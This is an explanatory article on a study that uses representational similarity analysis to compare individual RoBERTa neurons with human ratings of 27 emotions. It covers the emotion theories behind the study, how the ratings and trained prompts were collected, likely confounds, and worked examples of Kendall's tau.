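# Matching a language model's neurons to human attributes of emotion with representational similarity analysis

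## What does it mean to match a neuron to an attribute of emotion?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that respond to the same set of items, such as two brains, or a brain and a computer model. It measures how similar the responses to different items are within each system, then checks whether the two systems show the same pattern of similarities. Neuroscientists gave the method its present form in 2008, and researchers have since applied it to language models, the neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. One application is to test whether any of the numbers inside a language model varies across emotions as human judgements do. People can say how pleasant grief is, or how much control a person has over the events behind pride. A language model contains no such judgements in readable form, only many thousands of numbers that change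 with its input.

The main study of this kind is *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023; published in *iScience* in 2024). The team, psychologists and computer scientists mostly at Tsinghua University, compared human ratings of 27 emotions on 14 attributes with the values of 36,864 neurons in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model.

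Ratings and neuron values cannot be compared directly because they are on different scales. People rate an emotion's pleasantness from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). A neuron's value for the same emotion might be −0.4 or 3.1, with no unit, no fixed range and no end labelled "pleasant". But we can use either set of numbers to tell whether grief is more like remorse or more like joy, and RSA compares the two sets using only these similarities between emotions.

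### Emotion concepts and their attributes

An emotion concept is what a person or a model knows about an emotion, as distinct from feeling it. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the end of *Hamlet*, where Horatio bids the dying prince good night. A reader infers Horatio's grief and admiration without seeing his face or hearing his voice, and need not feel grief to do so. *The role of language in emotion* (Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, 2015) describes such knowledge as a large store of instances. What people know about fear includes a beating heart, sweaty palms, an urge to flee, and snakes, cliffs and intruders. This knowledge also varies between people. For example, some know that fear can involve attacking someone, and others know that it can involve smiling.

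Psychologists measure this knowledge by asking people to rate emotions on conceptual attributes, one at a time. The 14 attributes that Li and colleagues chose fall into three groups.

Two of them, valence and arousal, describe what the psychologist James Russell called core affect. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, used the term for states that people experience as simply feeling good or bad, energized or enervated. Valence is how good or bad a state feels, and arousal is how energized or enervated it feels. Together they distinguish many emotions. For example, relief and excitement are both pleasant, but excitement is much more activating. They distinguish fear from anger less well, because both are unpleasant and arousing.

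Appraisals help distinguish one emotion from another. An appraisal is a judgement of the event behind an emotion, and appraisal theories hold that emotions differ because people interpret events differently. Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, give the example of telling whether someone will feel angry or disappointed. They wrote 38 appraisal questions for their raters, including whether someone had caused the situation intentionally or it had happened by accident. Li and colleagues condensed answers to the same 38 questions into six attributes: control, fairness, relevance to oneself, relevance to others, expectedness, and familiarity.

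The remaining six attributes measure likeness to prototypical facial expressions: happy, angry, sad, fearful, surprised and disgusted. Raters judged how well each of the 27 emotions fits each face. Even an emotion that none of the faces depicts, such as remorse, therefore receives six scores.

### One neuron in a transformer

RoBERTa learned by filling in words that its developers had hidden at random in a huge body of text. Its architecture is a transformer, a stack of layers through which each piece of the text travels as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then processes the vector at each position separately:

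FFN(x) = GELU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the incoming vector, which has 768 entries in this version of RoBERTa. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and training sets all four. Multiplying x by W₁ and adding b₁ produces a longer list, of 3,072 numbers, and each entry in that list is the value of one neuron. For neuron number i the calculation is

vᵢ = x · wᵢ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the i-th column of W₁. The neuron's value, its activation, is thus a weighted sum of the incoming vector plus a constant. It is high when the vector points in the direction of the neuron's weights and negative when it points the other way. GELU is a fixed curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero. W₂ then turns the result back into 768 numbers. Twelve layers with 3,072 neurons each make up the total of 36,864.

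Li and colleagues read the neuron's values before GELU, so two emotions with values of −3 and −5 count as different. After GELU, though, both values are close to zero, and the rest of the network receives almost the same signal from the neuron.

Li and colleagues looked for emotion concepts in feed-forward neurons because earlier work had linked these neurons' values to specific model behaviours, and other studies had found that trained prompts for similar tasks produce similar neuron values. For each emotion, they trained a prompt that makes the model recognise it, and recorded every neuron's response. Each neuron has 27 numbers, one per emotion, and so does each human attribute.

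### Comparing patterns of likeness

To see how two such lists can match, suppose a host serves four dishes, asks the guests to rate each for spiciness from 1 to 9, and records how much water they drink with it. The curry scores 8, the chilli 7, the rice pudding 2 and the porridge 1. The guests drink 420, 390, 160 and 150 millilitres with them, respectively. Rating points and millilitres are different units, but the host can calculate how far apart each pair of dishes is on each measure.

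| Pair of dishes | Difference in spiciness | Difference in water (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Curry and porridge | 7 | 270 |
| Curry and rice pudding | 6 | 260 |
| Chilli and porridge | 6 | 240 |
| Chilli and rice pudding | 5 | 230 |
| Curry and chilli | 1 | 30 |
| Rice pudding and porridge | 1 | 10 |

Pairs of dishes that differ a lot in one column also differ a lot in the other, so RSA gives a high score. If the host had measured the water left in the jug instead, the order of the dishes would have reversed, but the size of every difference would have stayed the same, and so would the score. The score also doesn't explain why the two columns agree, since the guests may have drunk more because the hot dishes were also salty.

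Li and colleagues made this comparison with 27 emotions in place of the dishes, valence in place of spiciness and one neuron's activation in place of the water. A neuron matches valence if its activations are close together for emotions that people rate as similarly pleasant, and far apart for emotions that they rate differently. Its activation may be high for either the pleasant emotions or the unpleasant ones. A match depends on all 27 emotions together, so the neuron does not have to be active for only one emotion, such as grief.

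Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, developed the method because they wanted to test computer models against measured brain activity, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded cell or voxel (the small block of tissue that is the smallest element of a brain scan). The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two kinds of scanner. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore compared dissimilarity matrices, tables of how far apart each pair of items is, instead of the activity patterns themselves. *Representational maps in the brain* (Noda, Aschauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known application in which people and monkeys looked at the same pictures of animate and inanimate objects. Researchers scanned the people's brains and recorded from single cells in the monkeys. The two matrices were strikingly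 similar, with objects grouped by category in both.

Skerry and Saxe used RSA to choose between theories of emotion. In a scanner, 22 people read 200 short stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions in its main character. In one story, an airline loses a traveller's luggage and refuses to compensate her. Other people rated the stories on valence and arousal, on six basic emotions, and on the 38 appraisal questions. Skerry and Saxe then tested which set of ratings best reproduced the pattern of similarity between responses to the stories in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. In the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, the appraisals did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.08 per reader, against 0.06 for valence and arousal and 0.05 for the basic emotions. Scans of single readers are noisy, but these small differences were statistically reliable. The appraisals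 had no automatic advantage from being more numerous, because RSA fits no weights to the data. The experiment concerns what readers infer about someone else, which is knowledge of emotion in the sense used here.

Li and colleagues changed this procedure in two ways. They tested each attribute separately instead of comparing whole theories, and they compared each attribute with one neuron at a time instead of with a pattern across a region. They called the second step a "searchlight", a term from brain imaging. *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps* explains that a searchlight is a small sphere of voxels around a central one. Researchers test whether the voxels in the sphere together carry information about the experimental conditions, and they move the sphere through the brain to produce a map. In RoBERTa, the searchlight is a single neuron. A sphere would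 make little sense there, since neurons with neighbouring numbers in a layer have no special connection to each other.

Language researchers had taken up RSA a few years before. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, compared the model BERT with grammatical tree diagrams and found the closest agreement in its middle layers. They also pointed out that when RSA is applied to a whole representation, the score for sentence length may be low even if a program can read the length from the activations with high accuracy, because the activations encode so much else. RSA on a whole layer could miss valence for the same reason, which is an argument for scanning neurons one at a time. In the same year, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, compared several language models with one another and with brain scans of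 eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They warned that "merely demonstrating a correlation between two black boxes is clearly not sufficient", which applies to work on emotions as well.

### The dispute behind the comparison

Li and colleagues wanted evidence on an old disagreement in psychology, about whether language helps to form emotion categories or mainly reports them.

Basic-emotion theorists take the second position. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) argues that emotions evolved because they helped in dealing with fundamental life-tasks. Each has its own signal, physiology and antecedent events, and all start quickly, last briefly and come unbidden. Ekman presented this as an argument that went beyond the evidence at the time. In *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic*, Ekman and Cordaro (2011) define emotions as "discrete, automatic responses" that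 are preprogrammed and involuntary, though also shaped by life experience. A word such as "anger" denotes a family of related states. On this account, the state exists whether or not anyone has a word for it, and people use language to communicate it afterwards.

Constructionists regard an emotion as a compound. Lindquist and colleagues compare it to table salt, whose properties belong to neither sodium nor chlorine. In their account, an emotion's ingredients are sensations from the body, sensations from the outside world, and concept knowledge that gives both a meaning. A pounding heart in a dark alley becomes fear when a person uses what they know about fear to make sense of it. Words are the "glue" that holds very different instances of fear together as one category. Several experiments offer support for this account. When researchers impaired participants' access to the meaning of emotion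 words, the participants saw scowls and wrinkled noses as merely unpleasant. In another experiment, people who encountered words for fear before listening to unpleasant music later avoided risks more than people who had encountered words for anger. However, Lindquist and colleagues acknowledged that very little work had directly tested whether language supports the learning and use of emotion concepts.

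That test is difficult in humans, because everyone who has learned emotion words also has a body and senses. Showing people a word before a task changes how easily they access their knowledge of an emotion, but not the knowledge itself. Patients with semantic dementia, who lose their general knowledge of concepts, can no longer tell which emotion a face expresses, but the damaged brain region also connects to areas that process sensory information. RoBERTa has only received text. Li and colleagues compare it to people blind from birth, who know fairly well which colours resemble each other although they have learned this only from what others say. If neurons in RoBERTa separate emotions as human raters do, text alone can supply that part of an emotion concept. Li and colleagues also planned to switch off the matching neurons to see whether the model became worse at recognising emotions.

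The study's hypothesis comes from the constructionist side, and Kristen Lindquist co-wrote the study. A positive result would support the constructionist premise that language can carry emotion concepts, but a basic-emotion theorist could accept the result too. If evolved emotions differ in their causes and expressions, people will write about them differently, and a model can learn the difference from their writing. Li and colleagues rule out drawing any conclusion about whether emotional feelings are rooted in language.

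Constructionism does not predict complete success for a text-only model either. Lindquist and colleagues hold that emotion concepts include re-enacted bodily sensations, such as the heaviness of sadness, and abstract information, such as that sadness is about loss. RoBERTa can learn only what people have put into words. Arousal and the six faces are therefore a harder test for it than fairness or control, which people often write about.

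## How are human ratings and neuron activations obtained for the same emotions?

Li and colleagues started from a list of 27 emotion names. An emotion such as grief can't be presented to a person and to RoBERTa in the same form, whereas a person and a monkey can look at the same photograph. The human ratings came from people answering questions about each emotion, or about an event that had caused it. The RoBERTa activations came from prompts trained on Reddit comments. The two procedures share little besides the list, and each can affect the numbers in ways unrelated to emotion.

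### The list of emotions

The emotion names come from a dataset of labelled Reddit comments that Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues introduced in *GoEmotions* (2020). Twelve of the emotions are positive: admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride and relief. Eleven are negative: anger, annoyance, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, fear, grief, nervousness, remorse and sadness. Demszky and colleagues classed the other four (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise) as ambiguous.

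They chose this list after two pilot rounds, in which raters labelled 5,000 comments and could suggest emotions of their own. They dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness because raters rarely chose them, confused them with similar emotions or had trouble detecting them in text. Boredom, indifference and calmness are low-arousal states, so dropping them probably narrows the range of any arousal ratings.

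Every emotion has a one-line definition, such as "regret or guilty feeling" for remorse and "becoming aware of something" for realization. Li and colleagues showed these definitions to the people who rated the emotions, but RoBERTa never received them. The definitions could influence its activations only indirectly, because the people who labelled the Reddit comments had read them.

### Rating the 14 attributes

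Li and colleagues ran three experiments with English-speaking participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

| Attributes | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, arousal | 30 | Rate how each emotion makes you feel |
| Likeness to a happy, angry, sad, fearful, surprised and disgusted face | 30 | Rate how well each emotion fits each face |
| Control, fairness, relevance to oneself, relevance to others, expectedness, familiarity | 299 | Recall an event that caused one emotion and answer 38 questions about it |

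For valence and arousal, participants saw the emotions in random order and answered on nine-point scales. The valence scale had "neutral" at its midpoint, and the arousal scale ran from very calming to very arousing.

The face experiment also used nine-point scales, from very inconsistent to very consistent. Each of the six expressions appeared on two faces, one male and one female, each made by averaging many photographs. Each person gave 162 ratings, one for every pairing of the 27 emotions with the six expressions, such as how well gratitude fits a disgusted face.

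Because appraisals are judgements of events, the third experiment asked participants about events they had experienced. Li and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one emotion and asked for at least 100 words about a situation in which they had felt it. Participants then described the specific event that had caused the emotion in up to 50 words, which kept them from blending several events into one answer. Finally, they answered the 38 questions about that event. The sample was 299 people, including 148 women, with at least 11 participants for each emotion.

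Skerry and Saxe had already tested how informative the 38 questions were by having a classifier identify the emotion in a short story using only people's answers about it. The classifier chose the correct emotion out of 20 for 57% of the stories, compared with 65% for human readers and 5% for guessing.

Many of the questions overlap, however, and Li and colleagues wanted a few distinct attributes. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measures with a few weighted sums. In their table of 299 events by 38 answers, the first component is the weighted sum of answers that varies most from event to event. The second varies most among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They kept six components, chosen by parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the components that capture more variation than their random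 counterparts.

Components found this way tend to mix many questions and are hard to name. Li and colleagues therefore applied a varimax rotation, which recombines the six components so that each question correlates strongly with as few of them as possible. For example, a component that correlates mainly with questions about justice can reasonably be called "fairness". Each event receives a score on each of the six attributes, and an emotion's score on an attribute is the average over all its events.

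The rotation keeps the six components uncorrelated across the 299 events, but their averages for the 27 emotions can still correlate. The components can also overlap with valence, because some of Skerry and Saxe's questions are about pleasantness or whether the event suited the person's goals. Likeness to a happy face must overlap with valence too. The 14 attributes therefore probably represent fewer than 14 independent properties.

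### How reliable the ratings are

An average is useful only if the raters agree to some extent. Li and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient. For the appraisals, where different people rated different emotions, the coefficient is

ICC = (B − W) / B

Here B measures how much the emotions' average scores differ, and W measures how much people's ratings of the same emotion differ. The two are scaled so that, if the emotions do not really differ, they are equal on average and the coefficient is about 0. If everyone who rated the same emotion gave the same answer, W would be 0 and the coefficient would be 1. For the other two experiments, in which every participant rated all 27 emotions, Li and colleagues used a version of the coefficient that also estimates how much some people give higher ratings than others across all the emotions.

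All 14 coefficients were significantly above zero (p < .001 after correction for multiple tests), but a coefficient can be well above zero even when the ratings contain a lot of noise. Appraisal ratings are more exposed to noise because they average far fewer answers per emotion. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.3 on every attribute, the average of 30 ratings would have a reliability of 0.93, and the average of 11 would have 0.83. Noise in the ratings limits how well any neuron can match them. If fewer neurons match fairness than valence, the reason may be that fairness had fewer raters, rather than that RoBERTa encodes less about it.

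Averaging also hides disagreement between raters. If half of them imagine a birthday party when they rate surprise and the other half imagine a burst pipe, the average will fall near the middle of the valence scale, even though neither group considers surprise neutral.

### Which attributes people use to compare emotions

Li and colleagues chose the 14 attributes from psychological theories, but people may not rely on them when thinking about emotions. A fourth experiment examined whether they do, without mentioning any attribute.

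Sixty-one new participants rated how similar the two emotions in each pair were, from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). The screen showed all the emotion words and "neutral", with black borders marking the two to compare. The instructions gave no criterion for similarity. Participants had no time limit but were told to follow their first impression if they hesitated.

Twenty-seven emotions form 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. Li and colleagues subtracted each rating from 10, so that higher numbers meant greater dissimilarity, and arranged each person's answers in a dissimilarity matrix. They filled the three gaps in each person's data with the average of the other participants' answers. For each attribute, they also built a matrix of the distances between the emotions' scores. The attribute's weight is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between its matrix and the participants' matrices.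 For example, valence has a high weight if people tend to call two emotions dissimilar when one is pleasant and the other unpleasant.

Twelve of the 14 weights were significant, all except those for arousal and relevance to others. To check that the result did not depend on particular people or emotions, Li and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random samples of both.

The missing weight for arousal is surprising because arousal is one of the two parts of Russell's core affect. People may pay little attention to it when they compare emotion words freely. Another possible reason is that the GoEmotions list lacks boredom, indifference and calmness, which would have made differences in arousal more obvious.

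The term "weight" can also mislead, because Li and colleagues calculated each attribute's weight separately. In a regression, the attributes are fitted together to explain the same judgements, so each weight depends on the others. Here, if valence and likeness to a happy face order the emotions in nearly the same way, both receive a high weight, even if people use only one of them. In the ablation experiment, Li and colleagues compared these weights with the damage from switching off each attribute's neurons.

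### Training a prompt for each emotion

GoEmotions contains 58,009 English comments of 3 to 30 words or punctuation marks. The raters were 82 native English speakers from India. Three of them read each comment and marked the emotions that its writer expressed, or "neutral". If no two of the three agreed on any emotion, two more people rated the comment. Demszky and colleagues then removed every label that only one rater had chosen. *Expansion Quantization Network*, a 2024 paper on detecting emotions in text, reports that the resulting dataset has 43,410 comments for training, 5,426 for development and 5,427 for testing.

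Li and colleagues turned this dataset into 27 yes/no tasks. In the remorse task, the right answer is "yes" for every comment labeled remorse, such as "Guilty of doing this tbph", and "no" for the others.

They then trained a soft prompt for each task. An ordinary prompt consists of words, so it can only use the vectors that belong to words. A soft prompt consists of vectors that training can set to any values. Li and colleagues placed 100 such vectors, of 768 numbers each, before each comment, and a mask token (a marker for a blank) before them. RoBERTa fills the blank with "yes" or "no". Training looks for the prompt P that maximises

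Pr(blank = y | P, X)

where X stands for the vectors of the comment and y for the right answer. The prompt starts with random values. After each batch of comments, training changes P slightly in the direction that makes the right answers more probable. RoBERTa's own weights remain frozen.

The comparison requires RoBERTa's weights to stay frozen, so that any difference between a neuron's values for grief and joy must come from the prompts. If Li and colleagues had retrained RoBERTa itself for each emotion, they would have had 27 slightly different models, and neuron 5,000 in the grief model might not have had the same function as neuron 5,000 in the joy model. They compare prompting to priming in psychology, where a cue puts a person in a suitable state for the task that follows.

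Training starts from random values, so two runs for the same emotion produce different prompts. Li and colleagues therefore trained 12 prompts for each of the 27 emotions, 324 in total, each time with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices). According to the study's published code, thunlp's *Model Emotion* (2023), the training data also differed slightly between seeds.

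Average accuracy on the test comments ranged from 68.0% for realization to 96.4% for gratitude. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations across the 12 seeds.

| Emotion | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Accuracy (%) | Spread across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 | 96.4 | 0.4 |
| Love | 0.555 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| Admiration | 0.468 | 89.8 | 0.5 |
| Remorse | 0.358 | 89.2 | 13.5 |
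| Anger | 0.307 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| Grief | 0.095 | 81.7 | 14.0 |
| Nervousness | 0.144 | 71.6 | 11.9 |
| Relief | 0.185 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Realization | 0.155 | 68.0 | 5.7 |

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always. Across the 27 emotions, kappa and accuracy had a correlation of .797. An earlier version of the study instead measured agreement by correlating each rater's labels with the average of the other raters' labels, and found a correlation of .631 between agreement and accuracy.

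Li and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that RoBERTa has learned the understanding of emotions that people generally share. A simpler explanation is that when raters disagree about an emotion, such as nervousness, its labels contain more errors, which no model can predict. Obvious wording may also help both people and the model. Demszky and colleagues found that raters agreed most on emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement.

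### Reading out the neurons

To record the activations, Li and colleagues fed each trained prompt into RoBERTa without any comment. The input consisted only of the mask token, the 100 prompt vectors and the marker that opens a sentence. They then collected the value of every neuron and averaged it over the 12 seeds:

aᵢ(grief) = [vᵢ(grief prompt 1) + … + vᵢ(grief prompt 12)] / 12

where vᵢ is the value of neuron i before the GELU curve. The code can also return the values after the curve, so others could check whether the choice affects the results. For each emotion there are 36,864 averages, or 995,328 numbers for all 27.

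Leaving out the comments keeps their subject matter from affecting the activations. A comment about a dead dog, for example, would activate neurons that respond to dogs, and those values would count as part of the response to grief. Without comments, activations can differ between emotions only because the prompts differ. Each prompt also prepares RoBERTa to answer "yes" or "no", but to the extent that all 27 do this in the same way, it adds the same amount to every emotion's value, and that amount cancels when RSA takes differences.

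However, the resulting state is unusual because RoBERTa was originally trained on text and never received an input like this. The activations also describe the model when it is set up to classify whether a comment expresses grief. Li and colleagues assume that this setup depends on knowledge of grief. That seems plausible for a prompt that works well on varied comments, but a prompt that mostly makes the model detect a few words could also score well. For gratitude, detecting "thanks" and "thank" might be almost enough.

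### What else a trained prompt may carry

Some emotions are far more common on Reddit than others. Raters used the label admiration 30 times as often as grief, even though Demszky and colleagues had tried to balance the comments. This imbalance matters because RoBERTa has to fill the blank even when there is no comment to judge. If the prompt for a rare emotion was trained mostly on "no" examples, it may make the model more likely to answer "no". A neuron that helps to produce the word "no" would then separate rare emotions from common ones, regardless of what the emotions mean.

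How serious this is depends on the mix of "yes" and "no" comments in Li and colleagues' yes/no tasks. Admiration is 30 times as common as grief, so at most one comment in 30 can have the label grief. Always answering "no" would therefore be right for more than 96% of comments, yet the grief prompts reached only 81.7%. This suggests that Li and colleagues used a more even mix, in which case guessing would score about 50%. Demszky and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since the BERT classifier they trained on all the comments in their natural proportions did not correctly identify any case of grief in the test set.

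An even mix would remove most of the bias towards "no", but it would leave few examples to learn a rare emotion from. For grief, the standard deviation across seeds was 14 points, so some of the 12 trained prompts must have worked much better than others. Li and colleagues averaged the activations from all 12, which works well if the runs scatter around a common value. But if a few runs fail completely, the average lies between the state for grief and the state that a nearly random prompt produces.

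Such failures could even look like an effect of valence. The spread averages 8.5 points for the 11 negative emotions and 3.7 points for the 12 positive ones. If failed prompts push the activations towards a common "untrained" value, the activations for grief, fear, remorse, embarrassment and nervousness would become more similar for reasons unrelated to unpleasantness. This can't explain a strong match with valence by itself, because anger and annoyance had a small spread while pride and relief had a large one, but it could still raise or lower the scores of many neurons. One can check this with Li and colleagues' published accuracies by building one dissimilarity matrix from the accuracies and another from the spreads, then counting how many neurons match these better than they match valence.

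The labels pose a different problem because they are themselves human judgements about emotion. Some comments have several labels, and Demszky and colleagues found that raters often gave related ones, such as anger and annoyance, to the same comment. When they grouped the emotions by how raters had used them, the largest groups roughly matched positive and negative emotions. Prompts for related emotions are therefore trained partly on the same "yes" examples, and may produce similar activations for that reason. The raters also had bodies and feelings, so their labels may contain knowledge that does not come from language, which Li and colleagues wanted to exclude by using a text-only model.

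However, the labels shaped only the prompts. The neurons' weights come from RoBERTa's earlier training on text, and the prompts could use only distinctions that these weights already supported. Training the same prompts on a copy of RoBERTa with random weights could separate the two influences. If the copy's neurons matched the human ratings equally well, the match would come from the labels, whereas a much weaker match would mean that the original result came mostly from RoBERTa's knowledge of language.

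### Other ways to present an emotion to a model

The simplest alternative is to enter the emotion word alone or in a fixed sentence such as "She felt grief". This requires no training and no labelled comments, so uneven training and the raters' habits cannot affect the result. However, words also differ in how common they are and in what else they can mean. "Love" is much more common than "remorse", and "relief" can also mean aid or a carving. An early version of Li and colleagues' study included a comparison with GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 that gives each word a single vector for all its meanings.

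Researchers can also feed the labelled comments into the model and average each neuron's values over all comments about one emotion. This avoids the trained prompts and their failures, and using the same number of comments per emotion would prevent common emotions from having more precise averages. The method still depends on human labels, and the averages again reflect the comments' topics and wording as well as their emotions. If people on Reddit mostly express grief about deaths and admiration about drawings, a neuron that responds to drawings will seem to separate the two emotions.

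Stories written for the purpose give more control over topic. A researcher can have a language model write about the same workplace, family or journey once for each emotion, keep the length equal and forbid the word for the emotion. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* describes how Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories to find activation patterns for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Generated stories may be stereotyped, though. If the writing model gives every grieving character a rainy funeral, the pattern for grief will also reflect rain and funerals.

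Because these methods have different weaknesses, researchers can use one to check another. If a neuron separates the 27 emotions in the same way for trained prompts, single words and stories, uneven training, word frequency and incidental story details such as rainy funerals are unlikely explanations. A neuron that matches valence only with trained prompts may be responding to something in the training.

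## How is a dissimilarity matrix built for one neuron and compared with the ratings?

Every neuron has 27 averaged activations, one per emotion, and every attribute has 27 average ratings. To compare a neuron with an attribute, Li and colleagues turned each list into a table of distances between emotions. They then checked whether the distances were in the same order in both tables.

### From 27 numbers to 351 distances

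For neuron k, the entry for emotions i and j is

dₖ(i, j) = |aₖ(i) − aₖ(j)|

where aₖ(i) is the neuron's average activation for emotion i. For an attribute with average ratings s, such as valence, the entry is

d(i, j) = |s(i) − s(j)|

Li and colleagues call these Euclidean distances. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, which for single numbers is their difference without its sign.

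The full table has 27 rows and 27 columns. Its diagonal is all zeros because each emotion is at distance zero from itself, and the half above the diagonal repeats the half below. That leaves 351 distinct entries, one for each pair of emotions.

Adding 5 to a neuron's activation for every emotion would not change its table, because the table contains only differences. Multiplying every activation by ten would multiply every distance by ten but leave their order the same. A neuron whose activation varies only between 0.001 and 0.002 can therefore match valence as well as one that varies between −3 and 3. The score measures how the emotions are arranged relative to each other, not how much the neuron's activation depends on the emotion.

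### Kendall's tau, with four emotions

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two lists order the same items. Here the items are the distances. Take any two of them, such as joy–anger and joy–surprise. If the same one is larger in both tables, the comparison is concordant. If joy–anger is larger in one table and joy–surprise in the other, it is discordant. Then

τ = (C − D) / N

where C is the number of concordant comparisons, D is the number of discordant ones, and N is the number of all comparisons. Tau is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

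Suppose people rate the valence of joy as 8, surprise as 6, sadness as 3 and anger as 2. A neuron's activations for the same emotions are 0.90, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.22. The four emotions form six pairs, listed here from the smallest to the largest difference in valence.

| Pair | Distance in valence | Distance in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness and anger | 1 | 0.12 |
| Joy and surprise | 2 | 0.35 |
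| Surprise and sadness | 3 | 0.45 |
| Surprise and anger | 4 | 0.33 |
| Joy and sadness | 5 | 0.80 |
| Joy and anger | 6 | 0.68 |

Six distances allow 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 comparisons. If the match were perfect, the values in the right-hand column would increase from top to bottom. Three comparisons are out of order: 0.35 comes before 0.33, 0.45 comes before 0.33, and 0.80 comes before 0.68. The other 12 are concordant, so τ = (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.60.

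If we reverse the sign of every activation, the neuron is lowest for joy instead of highest, but all six distances stay the same and tau is still 0.60. If we instead calculate tau from the original activations and the ratings themselves, five of the six pairs of emotions (all except sadness and anger) are in the same order on both lists, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Reversing the sign changes this to −0.67.

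With 27 emotions, there are 351 pairwise distances, so calculating tau for one neuron and one attribute takes 61,425 comparisons. Li and colleagues calculated tau for every combination of 36,864 neurons and 14 attributes. With 516,096 combinations, it is hard to separate real matches from chance ones.

### Why ranks, and what happens to ties

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because an ordinary correlation assumes that distances in one system rise in proportion to distances in the other. They consider this questionable for brain data, since measured activity may reflect neural activity in a non-linear way. A similar doubt applies to human ratings, because the step from 8 to 9 on a pleasantness scale may mean more to people than the step from 5 to 6.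 There is also no reason to expect a neuron's activations to be exactly twice as far apart whenever the ratings are.

If two distances are tied in one table, the comparison between them is neither concordant nor discordant. One version of the coefficient, tau-a, still counts the comparison in N, so ties lower the score. Another version, tau-b, compensates by using a smaller denominator.

The difference between tau-a and tau-b matters when one of the tables is coarse. Suppose people only sort joy and surprise as pleasant, and sadness and anger as unpleasant, instead of rating valence from 1 to 9. Two distances are then 0 and four are 1, so seven of the 15 comparisons are ties. Of the other eight, seven are concordant and one is discordant. Tau-a falls from 0.60 to 0.40, but tau-b falls only to 0.55. Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a for comparing coarse models with detailed ones, because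 the other coefficients tend to favour the coarse ones.

Some of the 351 distances between valence ratings must be tied. Each rating is an average of 30 whole numbers between 1 and 9, so the distance between two ratings is a multiple of 1/30 and can take at most 241 values. These ties probably affect only about 1% of the 61,425 comparisons between distances, so the choice between tau-a and tau-b should make little difference to Li and colleagues' results.

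### One neuron puts the emotions on a line

A neuron has one number per emotion, so the 351 distances in its matrix are distances between 27 points on a line. For any three emotions, the largest distance is therefore the sum of the other two. In the example, joy and sadness are 0.80 apart, which is the 0.35 from joy to surprise plus the 0.45 from surprise to sadness. Grief, anger and fear can't all be separated by equal, nonzero distances in one neuron's matrix, even if people consider them equally different.

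Each attribute also puts the emotions on a line, so a neuron can in principle match any single attribute perfectly, but it cannot reproduce two at once. Suppose four emotions are at the corners of a square whose sides are valence and arousal. The last two columns show two imaginary neurons, one that adds arousal to valence and one that subtracts it.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Adding neuron | Subtracting neuron |
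|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Relief | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nervousness | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sadness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relief and nervousness are at opposite corners of the square, but the adding neuron has the same activation for both. Its matrix has a tau of 0 with each of the valence matrix, the arousal matrix, and the matrix of distances in the square, and so does the subtracting neuron's. But if we use the two neurons' activations together as coordinates, the straight-line distance is 1.41 between neighbouring corners and 2 between opposite corners, so the points form the original square, enlarged and rotated.

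A search through single neurons could therefore miss valence even if a model encodes it fully. The exact zeros come from the simple numbers in this example, and mixed neurons would usually score above zero with more emotions. Chrupała and Alishahi's results gave a reason to scan neurons one at a time, since other information in a layer can hide an attribute, but mixed neurons are a reason to examine groups as well.

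### Correlating activations with ratings directly

A single neuron can also be compared with a single attribute without matrices, by correlating its 27 activations with the 27 ratings. This is simpler and in most respects provides more information.

Correlating a neuron's activations directly with the ratings shows the direction of the relationship. Direction matters in RoBERTa because the GELU curve flattens strongly negative values. A neuron that is strongly positive for unpleasant emotions and strongly negative for pleasant ones therefore affects the rest of the network mainly when the emotion is unpleasant. A neuron with the opposite signs does so mainly when the emotion is pleasant, but RSA gives both neurons the same score. A researcher who wants to find both kinds can ignore the sign of the direct correlation, so RSA is not needed for this.

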